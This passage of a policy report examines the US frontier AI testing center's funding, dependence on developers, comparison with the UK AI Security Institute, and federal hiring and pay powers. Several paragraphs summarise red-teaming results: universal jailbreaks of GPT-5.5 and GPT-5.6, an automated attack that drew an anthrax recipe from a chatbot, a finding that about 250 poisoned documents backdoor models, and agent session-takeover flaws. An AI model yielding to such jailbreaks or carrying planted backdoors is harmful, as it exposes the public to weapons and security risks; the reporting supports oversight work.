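A developer is unlikely to hand over the files of an unreleased model, since anyone who copied them could run it. The center would normally send its questions to the developer's computers and receive the answers. The developer therefore provides the hardware, even if the government pays to use it.

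It is not publicly known whether the government does pay. When the center signed agreements with developers in May 2026, Chris Fall, then its director, said the collaborations "help us scale our work", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). He could have meant free computing, or just access to more models. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the part of its website describing the agreements the same month, without explanation. This made it harder for outsiders to find out what the companies provide.

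Free computing is common elsewhere in the field. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but has used free model access and computing credits from them. A similar arrangement would save the center a lot of money, but it would also let a developer limit testing without openly refusing it, by allowing fewer requests per hour or ending the credits a week early.

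The center needs no such help with Chinese models that anyone can download. It can run them on computers it owns or rents, without the developer knowing what it asks them. But it has to pay for all of the computing, so testing these models may use more of its budget than testing those of companies that cooperate.

### Does the center need to match the companies?

Inspectors are nearly always smaller than the industries they inspect. An auditor checks a sample of a bank's accounts, so it doesn't need as many employees as the bank. Most people at an AI company build products, sell them or keep them running, which the center has no reason to do. Company revenue is an even worse guide than staff numbers to how big the center should be, because it measures what customers pay. If OpenAI doubled its sales of the same model, the center would have no more testing to do.

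The center can also leave some tests to others. IFP argues that industry is already good at measuring general abilities, so even its larger version of the center would assign few people to measuring them. The government has an advantage in subjects such as nuclear and biological weapons, where it has classified information and its own experts.

The UK institute has shown that a government office much smaller than the companies can find problems they missed. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety information for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, but none that the center found. The center may have reported flaws privately, but if the difference is real, it suggests that the center is too small or has too little access, even by the standards of a small inspector.

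Size relative to industry matters in two ways. The center competes with the companies for the same people, so higher pay in industry makes each tester harder to replace. The companies also decide how much there is to test. If three of them release major models in the same month, five people on the Cyber team must choose which one to examine properly.

A better question is what the center would need to check a company's most important safety claim without relying on the company's word. The minimum would probably include:

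- at least two specialists in each subject, so that they can check each other's work and one resignation does not stop it
- test questions that the developer has not seen
- enough computing under the center's own control to repeat the company's main results
- the same model that the company plans to release, with its safeguards off, early enough to fix a problem
- freedom to report a bad result to other officials without the company's consent

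A center with 30 people could meet the first condition in a few subjects, and it can write its own questions. It would struggle to meet the third on a $10 million budget, and the fourth depends on the developer. IFP estimates that the cheapest version of the center that could still do useful work would cost $26 million a year. It based its estimates partly on conversations with evaluation organizations, some of which might benefit from a larger government program. Even so, the sum does not look excessive compared with the cost of the individual tests.

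### When testers depend on the companies

A developer that hosts a test could see the questions. If they enter its training data, its next model may do well because it was trained on them. Contracts and technical controls can reduce this risk, but the center would find it hard to verify that no copy remained. The center also cannot put classified material into an ordinary commercial system, so it is hardest to test models on the subjects the government knows most about.

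The testers' incentives are a less obvious problem. If the center found that a model was much better at hacking than its developer claimed, and the developer disagreed, a careful manager might soften the report to protect access to the company's next model, and the public would probably never know. The center's access to unreleased models is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it seems.

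Kratsios's tours of duty could add to this pressure. Someone who comes from an AI company for two years and expects to go back has a reason not to offend her next employer, even after she has sold her shares. But career officials with no industry experience might not recognize a misleading result. A mix of both would help, though it is hard to arrange in teams of five.

Companies also make tools that testers need. Testers with 4,000 records to check can have another AI model read them and select the suspicious ones for human review. This saves a lot of expert time, but the best model may come from the company being tested, or may overlook the same kinds of mistakes. A cautious evaluator would use models from several developers and have people read a random sample of the records that no model selected.

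### Outside evaluators

Private and nonprofit evaluators could take on some of this work. They can hire faster than the government and pay more than the General Schedule allows, and some have experience with unreleased models. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had both promoted independent evaluation firms. If such firms handled general abilities and ordinary product safety, the center could concentrate on national security.

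But outside evaluators depend on the companies even more than the center does. The companies can restrict what the evaluators see or stop using them. A firm that earns most of its income from three developers cannot easily afford to lose one, and a developer can choose the evaluator whose methods it prefers. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, told the Associated Press that the growth in evaluations by companies and the evaluators they hire leaves the mission of government testers unclear.

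The government could pay the evaluators instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a research center that the Commerce Department would fund and an outside organization would run, because no existing federal institution has enough flexibility, scale and technical depth. The companies would then no longer control the evaluators' income, but the evaluators would still need their permission to test an unreleased model. The center would also still need enough experts of its own to write the contracts and notice when a contractor had done a test badly.

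## Comparison with the UK AI Security Institute

The center's closest foreign counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute. Like the center, it tests frontier models, often before release, and needs the consent of the companies that make them. Both offices began in 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute", and both governments dropped "safety" from the name in 2025. The British government gives its institute several times as much money as Congress gives the center, and lets it publish its findings.

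The work of AISI and the center overlaps, but AISI also funds research that is not among the center's listed tasks. It studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, how to keep control of systems that do not, and how AI could influence people's views.

### The UK budget

DSIT (2025), the science and technology department that ran the institute until July 2026, budgeted £66 million for it in the year to March 2026 and £60 million in each of the next four years. According to a footnote, £60 million a year is enough "to maintain current operations", but it is a 9 percent cut in cash terms, and inflation will make the cut larger. The department treats the figures as a guide and may move money between years. Even so, the institute's managers knew in October 2025 roughly what they could spend until March 2030, while managers at the center still did not know in early December 2026 what they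 could spend in January.

On October 24, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. The Budget confirmed the money days later, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The Treasury's announcement does not state how many years the money covers, but if spread evenly over the three years from April 2027, it would raise the annual budget to £100 million.

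*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026 published in The Indian Express, gives a much larger figure of £360 million. That is six times the annual plan, so it must cover several years. The article compares it with the roughly $10 million the center would receive "this year", which makes the gap look far wider than it is.

### One-eighth or one-sixth

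The center gets about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the UK institute had almost six times the center's funding. Neither report gives the UK amount behind its ratio, but simple arithmetic reproduces both ratios. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound.

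| UK budget | In dollars | Multiple of the center's $10 million | Multiple of $15 million, with the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 million (2026–27) | $80.4 million | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| £66 million (2025–26) | $88.4 million | 8.8 | 5.9 |

The Associated Press figure is consistent with comparing £60 million for the UK institute with the center's appropriation alone. Transformer explicitly includes half of the $10 million modernization loan in the center's funding, and its ratio is consistent with £66 million for the UK institute.

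Most of the difference comes from the loan, which raises the center's funding by half and so cuts the ratio by a third. Using the older UK budget changes the ratio by only about a tenth, and a ten-cent move in the exchange rate changes it by 7 or 8 percent.

One-eighth is the better figure for late 2026, because by then the loan period was over and the UK budget had fallen to £60 million. Transformer seems to have compared the center's 2026 funding with a UK budget that had ended in March. With the newer UK budget, the ratio would have been "more than five times".

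The UK institute should be compared with the US center rather than with all of NIST's AI work. Most of NIST's AI money, about $56 million in fiscal 2026, goes to research and standards outside the center, and Britain funds its own measurement laboratories separately, with £131 million in 2026–27. If all of NIST's AI work were counted, the UK institute would have less than one and a half times as much money. Relative to the size of each government, the gap is much wider. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share as the UK.

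### Computing

The UK institute says it also has priority access to national computers worth more than £1.5 billion. That is over twenty times its annual budget, so other funds must pay for the machines, and the £60 million understates the institute's resources. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025.

The institute shares these machines with other researchers. The machines are most useful for models the institute can run itself and for experiments that involve training a model. For unreleased commercial models, the institute would normally still need the developer's computers, as the center does.

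### How Britain recruited its staff

The institute grew out of a taskforce that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up in 2023 with £100 million. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to the prime minister. AISI still describes itself as "a startup in the government", and it recruited its leaders from government, AI companies and academia. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. The chief scientist and the research director had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

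The institute had more than 100 technical staff by the spring of 2026, according to DSIT (2026). The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in total, which is probably too low because the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams.

Special pay helped, but less than one might expect. In its 2025 job advertisements, the institute offered technical staff about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, combining an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical allowance". For the most senior posts, the allowance was more than half of the total. This lets the institute pay specialists far more than other civil servants of the same grade without making them managers.

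But £145,000 is about $194,000, slightly less than the top General Schedule salary in Washington. London's technology companies generally pay less than those in San Francisco, so a British specialist gives up less pay by joining the government than an American does. Some Americans have joined the institute anyway. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard graduate who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose it over a job in San Francisco. The center cannot recruit foreign specialists because its applicants must be U.S. citizens.

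If the center has about 30 employees, the UK institute has at least three times that many technical staff and eight times the center's funding. That is up to $800,000 for each technical employee at the institute, compared with about $330,000 for each person at the center. The institute's funding also has to cover policy and support staff, but it leaves much more for outside work.

The institute funds some of that outside work through research grants. It can provide more than £15 million over more than one year, about twice the center's annual appropriation. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes a £5 million program that offered up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects. Another program, the Alignment Project, is distributing up to £27 million from a group of funders, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial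 Intelligence* (2026). Grants give the institute the help of university researchers who would not leave for a government job, and other recipients may later apply to work there.

### What the two offices have published

The UK institute had tested more than 30 models by the spring of 2026. NIST reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. One model can go through several evaluations, so these counts don't show which office tested more, but they suggest that the center was busy.

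The public can read much more of the British work. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

The institute then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that the simulation had no defenders, no security monitoring and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are therefore good evidence about poorly protected networks but weak evidence about well-defended ones. No model had completed a second simulation, a seven-step attack on industrial equipment. Outsiders can make these distinctions only because the institute published how it ran the tests.

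The same testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. A universal jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards on a whole class of harmful requests instead of just one. The New York Times describes this kind of work in a case where four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it gave them a list of equipment and a recipe.

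The institute also does research that is not tied to a particular model release. A minister's June 2026 answer to UK Parliament (2026) mentions a large study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text in a model's training data. The study, conducted with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in every model tested, whatever its size.

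The center's public record was respectable too until June 2026, when the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. By then it had published assessments of Chinese models, and in September 2025 OpenAI credited it with finding two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a known technique could have taken over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

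### Credits in company system cards

Developers usually release a system card with a new model. The card describes the model's abilities, its safeguards and the tests it went through. Transformer found vulnerabilities credited to the UK institute in these cards, but none credited to the center.

According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 credits the UK institute with finding universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

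OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.5 makes the center look better. It has separate sections on the center's tests of the model's biological and hacking abilities, and another on the UK institute's hacking tests. So the center was testing OpenAI's models a few months before GPT-5.6, and OpenAI was willing to name it.

A count of vulnerabilities also leaves out much of a testing office's work. Testers find vulnerabilities when they attack a model's safeguards, but not when they measure its abilities with the safeguards off. An office that spent most of its time measuring abilities would therefore get few credits of the kind Transformer counted.

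The center did test Fable's safeguards, though. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new versions "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The center may well have reached that conclusion, but the public has only the account of Anthropic, which benefits from it, and cannot see how long the researchers spent testing, which attacks they used or whether they had reservations.

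Some of the center's findings may also be classified or unpublished because details of a biological or nuclear test could help an attacker. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the missing credits, since the UK institute also works closely with intelligence and defense agencies and companies still credit it. A company can report in a card that a government tester found a serious jailbreak without explaining how to repeat it, and OpenAI disclosed the center's ChatGPT Agent findings in 2025 after fixing the flaws.

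The center may have found fewer weaknesses in these models, spent less time looking for them, or asked the companies not to name it. The first two explanations are easy to believe because its Cyber team has about five people. The public evidence supports a British lead in testing safeguards, but it gives little basis for judging which office is better at measuring dangerous abilities.

### Political support and its limits

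The UK institute has no more power to block a release than the center does. The trade outlet Forkast points out that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely despite the jailbreaks. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's work before release had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualized images (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The institute does not list such images among its research areas, but she was right that voluntary testing does not prevent a company from releasing a harmful product.

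Leung can take the institute's findings directly to the prime minister, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organizations on defending their systems. Transformer therefore considers the institute more influential than the US center.

Its political support has also lasted through two changes of prime minister, one of which brought a different party to power. In July 2026 Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day in office and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random. Three months after the move, Burnham's government announced the extra £120 million.

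The institute is close to ministers, but that does not make it answerable to Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee complained in September 2026 that it had waited almost two months for the institute to answer a meeting request. The institute then offered a date when members would be away.

There is a reasonable argument against the United States paying to duplicate every test that the UK institute runs. The two offices have an agreement to share research and testing, and ministers told the UK Parliament in February 2025 that the institute would share its research with allies. But British testers depend on American companies and the American government for access. In June 2026 the US administration put export controls on Mythos and Fable, and similar controls could shut out a foreign tester when the results matter most.

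### Would more money close the gap?

With $80 million a year, the center could have fifteen people on its Cyber team instead of five, repeat more of the companies' tests and pay universities to work on problems it has no time for.

The center stopped publishing because of a decision by the administration, not a lack of money. The center had found the ChatGPT Agent flaws and published its assessments of Chinese models on its existing budget. A larger appropriation would not have reversed that decision, and reversing it would have cost almost nothing.

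The UK institute has had money, ministers' support and freedom to publish all at once, so the comparison cannot show how well it would have done with only one of them. These advantages probably reinforce each other. Security experts widely cited the institute's Mythos findings, so a Treasury official considering another £120 million could see what the earlier money had bought. A member of Congress deciding whether the center deserves $27 million has much less evidence to judge by, unless its staff brief her privately.

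## How the government can hire and pay AI specialists

Even with a larger budget, the center's managers would have to find people, make them offers and get them started, and ordinary federal hiring is badly suited to this. Several laws provide ways around parts of it, and NIST has two special powers that most agencies lack.

### Why ordinary hiring is slow

Before an agency advertises a job, its personnel office must assign the job a standard government occupation and a grade, which determine who qualifies and what the job pays. The government has no standard occupation for testing AI models, so NIST advertised jobs at the center as information technology work. For a post on the Frontier Assessment team, NIST asked for IT experience that showed "customer service" and "attention to detail". A doctorate did not count toward the qualifications, though research experience did. Reviewers would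 read only the first two pages of a résumé, which is little room for a researcher with many publications.

In ordinary hiring, personnel specialists rate the applicants. They may know little about machine learning and can easily mistake a résumé with the right words for a strong one. The process takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force* by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI warns that an AI crisis could require outside experts within days.

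Security clearance usually takes another two to six months, and longer if investigators must examine foreign business ties. Agencies can issue an interim clearance if the first checks raise no concerns, but LawAI finds that agencies use this option unevenly. The center's announcement did not list a clearance as a requirement, so a new tester could probably begin with unclassified work, but she could not see classified test questions about nuclear or biological weapons until her clearance came through.

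Ethics rules also complicate hiring. It is a crime for a federal employee to take part in a government matter that affects her own finances, with some exceptions for small holdings. New employees at the center must disclose their finances within 30 days of starting. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company can either sell them or stay out of any matter that affects their value. Finding a buyer may be hard if the shares don't trade publicly.

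Most government engineers can manage to stay out of matters that affect companies whose shares they own. Someone who repairs a benefits website at the Treasury, for example, rarely makes decisions about OpenAI. At the center, an engineer with Anthropic shares could not test Anthropic's models. She might also have to avoid OpenAI's, because a bad result for one company can help its rival, and that would leave her little to do.

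### The special powers

Each power removes only some of these obstacles. The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) controls access to several of these powers.

| Power | Who can use it | How long an appointment lasts | Highest basic pay in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Agencies, for occupations with a shortage or critical need | Permanent or temporary; up to four years in the center's 2026 vacancies | $197,200 at NIST |
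| Excepted service, Schedule A | Agencies, for types of jobs that OPM lists | One to two years in the Tech Force | Normally $197,200 |
| NIST's pay bands | NIST | As long as the job | $197,200 |
| Critical technical experts | NIST, for up to 15 people | No limit in the law, but the power expires on August 9, 2027 | $292,300 |
| Senior scientific (ST) and senior-level (SL) posts | Agencies to which OPM has allotted such posts | Usually permanent | $228,000 |
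| Critical pay | Agencies, with OPM's approval for each post | As long as the approval lasts | $253,100 |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Agencies borrowing from universities, nonprofits and state governments | Two years, extendable to four | By agreement, often the person's existing salary |
| Detail | Agencies borrowing from each other | By agreement, often a few months at a time | The person's existing federal salary |

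**Direct hire.** On December 29, 2023, OPM allowed every agency to hire AI specialists directly. The permission covers computer scientists, computer engineers and IT specialists from GS-9 to GS-15 (PSHRA, *OPM approves direct hire authority to aid AI talent search*). It runs to the end of 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner (MeriTalk, *OPM authorizes direct hire authority for AI roles*). But agencies could use it only for people whose work directly carried out Biden's AI order (Federal News Network, *New direct hire authority aims to assist agencies with AI talent surge*). Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so it is unclear what the permission still covers.

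The center probably does not depend on OPM's 2023 direct-hire permission. OPM based that permission on a "critical hiring need" across the government, whereas the center's vacancy notices cite a "severe shortage of candidates" at NIST. NIST had used the same wording for the AI Safety Institute, so it seems to have its own direct-hire power.

Direct hire shortens selection, but it doesn't raise pay or speed up security clearance. It can also come with little job security. NIST warned in its announcement that recruits might have to serve a trial year, then lose their jobs unless officials certified in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Candidates who know that NIST dismissed recent recruits in 2025 will probably take this warning seriously.

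**Excepted service.** Schedule A is one of the lists of excepted jobs. OPM's Biden-era Schedule A permission was little use for hiring people to test models, because it covered only temporary jobs supporting AI adoption and excluded technical AI positions (Government Executive, 2024). OPM's newer recruitment drive, the Tech Force, uses Schedule A to hire engineers.

NIST has five pay bands for scientists and engineers. In Washington, the fourth band runs from $121,785 to $187,093 for people who do not supervise others, and the fifth from $169,279 to $197,200, according to NIST's *2026 DCB pay chart* (2026). A manager can place a talented newcomer high in a band instead of making her wait years for step increases.

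The bands do not raise the overall cap on pay. Under the base rates in the Federal Register's *Adjustments of Certain Rates of Pay* (2025) and Washington's 33.94 percent local supplement, a GS-15 employee at step 10 would earn about $220,000. The law caps that pay at $197,200, which GS-15 employees there reach at step 6. The same cap applies in San Francisco, where the center has its other office and competes most directly with AI companies for staff.

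NIST's plan for 34 new jobs at the center hardly uses the bands' flexibility. The three salaries it budgeted are exactly the lowest Washington rates for GS-15, GS-14 and GS-10. Paying the 31 people in the upper two groups the maximum would cost about $1.4 million more a year, before benefits. The request may follow a budgeting convention, but a manager who wanted to make better offers would have to find the extra money elsewhere.

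NIST's strongest hiring power covers **critical technical experts**. In August 2022, Congress allowed NIST to appoint up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals without following the usual laws on appointments, classification and pay. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* lets them earn as much as the Vice President, whose official pay rate is $292,300 in 2026.

The 15 posts are for all of NIST, so the center has to compete for them with every other field, including quantum physics. There is no public count of how many NIST has filled. The center's budget also limits hiring. Fifteen people at the maximum salary would cost about $4.4 million, or $7.9 million with IFP's allowance for benefits and overhead. The larger figure is nearly four-fifths of the center's annual appropriation. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill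 from Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and three colleagues, would raise the limit to 30 people and extend the power to the end of 2035.

**Senior posts.** ST posts are for leading researchers, and SL posts are for other senior experts whose main job is not managing people. Both have the same pay range as the government's senior executives, from $151,661 to $228,000, or up to $209,600 in agencies without a certified appraisal system. IFP expects the center to need such posts for senior researchers and team leads. They suit people who want a long government career better than people who want to join for a short time.

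Critical pay raises the salary of an existing post. An agency has to persuade OPM, which consults the White House budget office, that the work requires extremely rare expertise and is critical to the agency's mission. The salary can then reach $253,100, or more if the President approves. Congress allows at most 800 such posts across the government. NIST's expert posts pay more and do not need OPM's approval, so critical pay would matter mainly after those posts were full or NIST's power to fill them had expired.

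NIST can borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The home institution can keep paying the person's salary, and NIST can reimburse all, part or none of it, so a well-paid professor need not take a pay cut. This route is attractive for university experts in biology or computer security, but not for engineers at AI companies.

In a detail, one agency lends an employee to another. The employee keeps their job, pay and usually their clearance, so they can be useful almost immediately. But the lending agency loses them for that time, and long-standing federal spending rules restrict lending staff without reimbursement unless the detail also serves the lending agency's own work. IFP suggests both methods as stopgaps and thinks they would not be enough even for its cheapest version of the center.

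### One engineer, two routes

Suppose a research engineer who earns $300,000 a year plus equity at an AI company applies to the center on February 3. NIST's actual Frontier Assessment vacancy was open from February 3 to February 23, 2026, according to FreshGovJobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026).

If she were hired through the ordinary competitive process at average speed, she would start work in mid-May. If her clearance process began then and took two to six months, she could start reading classified material sometime between mid-July and mid-November.

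With direct hire, the manager could interview her as soon as the vacancy closed. If selection and paperwork took six weeks, which is optimistic but possible, she would start on April 6 and have her clearance between early June and early October. She would have waited about two months for the job. In November 2026, Jennifer Anastasoff of the Tech Talent Project proposed two months as a practical test for agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*. Candidates often accept another job if the government takes much longer.

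Her pay would be the same by either route, because NIST's pay bands apply to both. In the top band she would earn between $169,279 and $197,200, a cut of 34 to 44 percent. If the director of NIST gave her one of the 15 expert posts instead, she could earn $292,300. Over two years, she would then give up about $15,000 in salary, compared with at least $206,000 in the top band.

The government can already come close to matching the base pay of a research engineer on an ordinary industry salary. It cannot replace her equity, and she would still have to decide what to do with the shares she owns. Government pay also falls far short for a top manager like OpenAI's head of preparedness, whose advertised salary is almost twice the Vice President's.

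### The AI talent surge

Biden's October 2023 executive order called for a rapid increase in the number of AI specialists in government but set no numerical target, so it is hard to say whether this "talent surge" succeeded. Agencies hired about 250 people in the first year, according to LawAI, which is few for a government with hundreds of offices.

Some outside experts did join the AI Safety Institute in this period. In April 2024, the Commerce Department announced several new leaders for the institute. Besides Paul Christiano, they included Mark Latonero, who came from the White House science office to lead international work, according to Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024).

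Fast appointments can cause resentment among existing staff. Before Christiano's appointment was announced, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported anonymous complaints that the department had rushed him through the process without telling employees. It also reported fears that his ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI risk, would damage NIST's reputation for objectivity. Anonymous complaints are weak evidence of how widespread the anger was, and Christiano was still at the center more than two years later. But an open competition gives colleagues less reason to suspect that someone got the job through connections.

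### The Tech Force

OPM announced the U.S. Tech Force on December 15, 2025. The program aimed to hire about 1,000 technologists a year for terms of one or two years, mostly people early in their careers, under managers on leave from technology companies. It followed the loss of almost 20,000 technology workers in the 2025 workforce cuts, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). OPM director Scott Kupor said all 1,000 might be in place by the end of March 2026.

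By late May, agencies had hired 180 to 200 people for the Tech Force, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June. On November 17, Kupor put the number at "just about 500", half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. If the program's own count is right, the Tech Force missed its first-year target but has grown quickly since the summer, and it is already twice as large as the talent surge was after a similar period.

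The Tech Force pays generously by federal standards. Its recruits enter at around GS-14 and earn $150,000 to $200,000, whereas the U.S. Digital Corps, an older program for young technologists, started its Washington fellows at $86,000. One person familiar with the Tech Force told Nextgov/FCW that its applicants lack the typical experience of a GS-14 employee and that their pay might hurt morale among their new colleagues.

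The slow start in May suggests that the delays came after selection, because most of the people hired by then had already passed the selection process. OPM put applicants through a technical assessment, a résumé review and an interview, then gave agencies a shared list of those who passed (Federal News Network, 2026). Agencies had to make the offers, do the paperwork and pay the salaries. Kupor said that some personnel officials were confused about which rules applied and that agencies were not used to hiring from a central list. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, complained in June about how long it took to bring people in after selection.

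The government later began testing AI agents that interview Tech Force applicants, according to CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say*. This may save recruiters time in early screening, but it would not have helped the 170 or more people who had been hired in May and were waiting to start.

The Presidential Management Fellows Program, an older program for graduates, had a similar weakness. OPM chose the finalists but left the hiring to agencies, which had to pay an $8,000 fee for each person they hired. In the ten years before the program closed in 2025, an average of half the finalists did not get a federal job. LawAI suggests that Congress give agencies money specifically for Tech Force recruits, and that OPM match candidates with agencies so that the agencies don't all compete for the same people.

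### How many recruits went to frontier AI testing

Neither drive has published how many of its recruits went to frontier AI testing. The center had around 30 people in mid-2026. Even if all of them had come through the talent surge, they would have been about 12 percent of the surge's 250 recruits, and the true share is surely lower.

There is no public evidence that the Tech Force has sent anyone to the center. The Tech Force's listed projects are deploying AI in agencies, building applications, modernizing data and improving online services. LawAI notes that the list omits AI testing and argues that adding it would attract better applicants, because little comparable work is available outside government.

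That could still happen. Kupor plans separate tracks for individual departments (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*), and NASA has had its own since March. A Commerce Department track could supply young engineers to build testing software. But the center would have to pay them from its own budget, and five recruits at Tech Force rates would cost $750,000 to $1 million a year in salaries alone. The recruits also could not replace people with years of experience in attacking models or assessing biological risks.

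### Short tours of duty

Kratsios, the White House science director, wants the center to use tours of duty, and there is a good case for them. Methods for training and attacking models change quickly, so a person who left an AI company last month knows things that a career official may not learn for a year. Many people who would not accept lower pay for twenty years will also accept it for two.

Short terms of public service do seem to attract applicants. NobleReach, a nonprofit that places young technologists in public service, had 250 applicants for the 20 places in its first group, and later groups drew 1,300 and 3,000, according to its chief executive, who spoke at the same November 2026 event as Anastasoff. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has for decades relied on program managers who usually stay three to five years.

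The main drawback of short tours is lost knowledge. Suppose a post at the center is empty for three months between employees, and each newcomer needs six months to become fully effective. With two-year tours, the center gets 18 fully effective months out of every 27, or 67 percent. With four-year tours, it gets 42 out of 51, or 82 percent. An office with 30 posts would therefore have about 25 fully effective people with four-year tours, but only 20 with two-year tours. The exact numbers depend on my assumptions, but short tours lose a lot of working time whenever hiring is slow.

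Staff turnover would do the most damage in work that relies on records. A tester who has followed one developer's models for four years can notice when the company changes how it reports a result, while her replacement may accept the new version without question. Good notes help, but people rarely write down everything they know about a difficult test.

Longer service would reduce this loss, and there are proposals to encourage it. A bill from Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, would give technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). LawAI notes that the President could do something similar by executive order, letting people who complete a tour apply for permanent jobs without competing against the public. Peace Corps alumni already have this right, usually for one to three years.

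Conflicts of interest are harder to fix. In March 2026, the Justice Department approved OPM's plan to let Tech Force managers from private companies keep their deferred pay, such as shares they have not yet fully earned. This makes recruitment much easier, but Nextgov/FCW reported that the plan worried ethics experts. The program's partners include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, all of which have agreements with the center to test their models. A manager on leave from one of these companies might reasonably help the Treasury replace an old database, but she should not lead a test of her employer's model, or a competitor's, while the value of her deferred pay depends on the result.

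Young's bill would add checks on people who work for an agency without being federal employees. They would have to certify that they will not perform tasks reserved for officials, and inspectors general would report every year on who pays them. These checks would not apply to Tech Force recruits, because they are federal employees.

The center would probably work best with a permanent core and some temporary staff. Each team could have two or three long-term employees who keep the records and make the final judgment on tests, and two people on staggered terms of up to four years who bring recent experience. Temporary staff from AI companies would have to sell their shares first, and the center would have to accept that some good candidates would refuse. Candidates may also wonder how secure the job is, since in 2026 officials removed a director who had come from Anthropic.

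### Authority, money or willingness

The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* attributes the government's lack of AI experts to problems including low pay, slow hiring and the center's inadequate funding. All of these problems are real, but some matter more than others at the center's present size.

Current law gives the center enough authority to hire and pay AI specialists at its present size. NIST can hire testers without ranking the applicants, start them high in a pay band and offer up to 15 experts salaries of nearly $300,000 each. The law would seriously limit hiring if the center grew to several times that size and needed dozens of senior people from industry.

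Money limits the center's hiring more than its hiring powers do, and better powers would do little without a larger budget for salaries. The center already has about as many people as $10 million can pay for, and in autumn 2026 none of its teams was hiring.

Still, money is only part of the explanation. NIST left about a quarter of its 2025 AI appropriation uncommitted. Its February 2026 vacancy offered at most $197,200, although the law allowed much more for an expert post. The law did not force NIST to make these choices, though the agency may have had good reasons, such as fairness to existing staff or a wish to save its 15 expert posts for other fields.

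Leaders can also speed up the existing system. Clearances have sometimes taken days instead of months when an agency head or the White House prioritized them, according to LawAI. Kupor is well placed to help. In October 2026, Trump named him as one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new group that coordinates federal AI policy, as reported in the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

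If Congress provides the $27 million, willingness will matter more, because the center will then have salaries to offer. If the money arrives at the end of January 2027, NIST will have just over six months to use its best hiring power, the authority to appoint critical technical experts, before it expires on August 9.

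## The 2025 workforce cuts at NIST and other technology offices

NIST lost more than 700 employees in 2025, roughly a sixth of its staff, but it fired only about a tenth of those who left. In February, news outlets reported a plan to dismiss up to 500 people, and some concluded that the AI Safety Institute would not survive. NIST then dismissed far fewer people, none of them technical staff.

### The February plan and the March dismissals

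Trump froze federal hiring on his first day back in office. On January 28, 2025, OPM emailed federal workers an offer titled "A Fork in the Road", according to the science magazine Eos. Employees who agreed to resign could keep their full pay until September 30, or until December 31 if they were eligible to retire.

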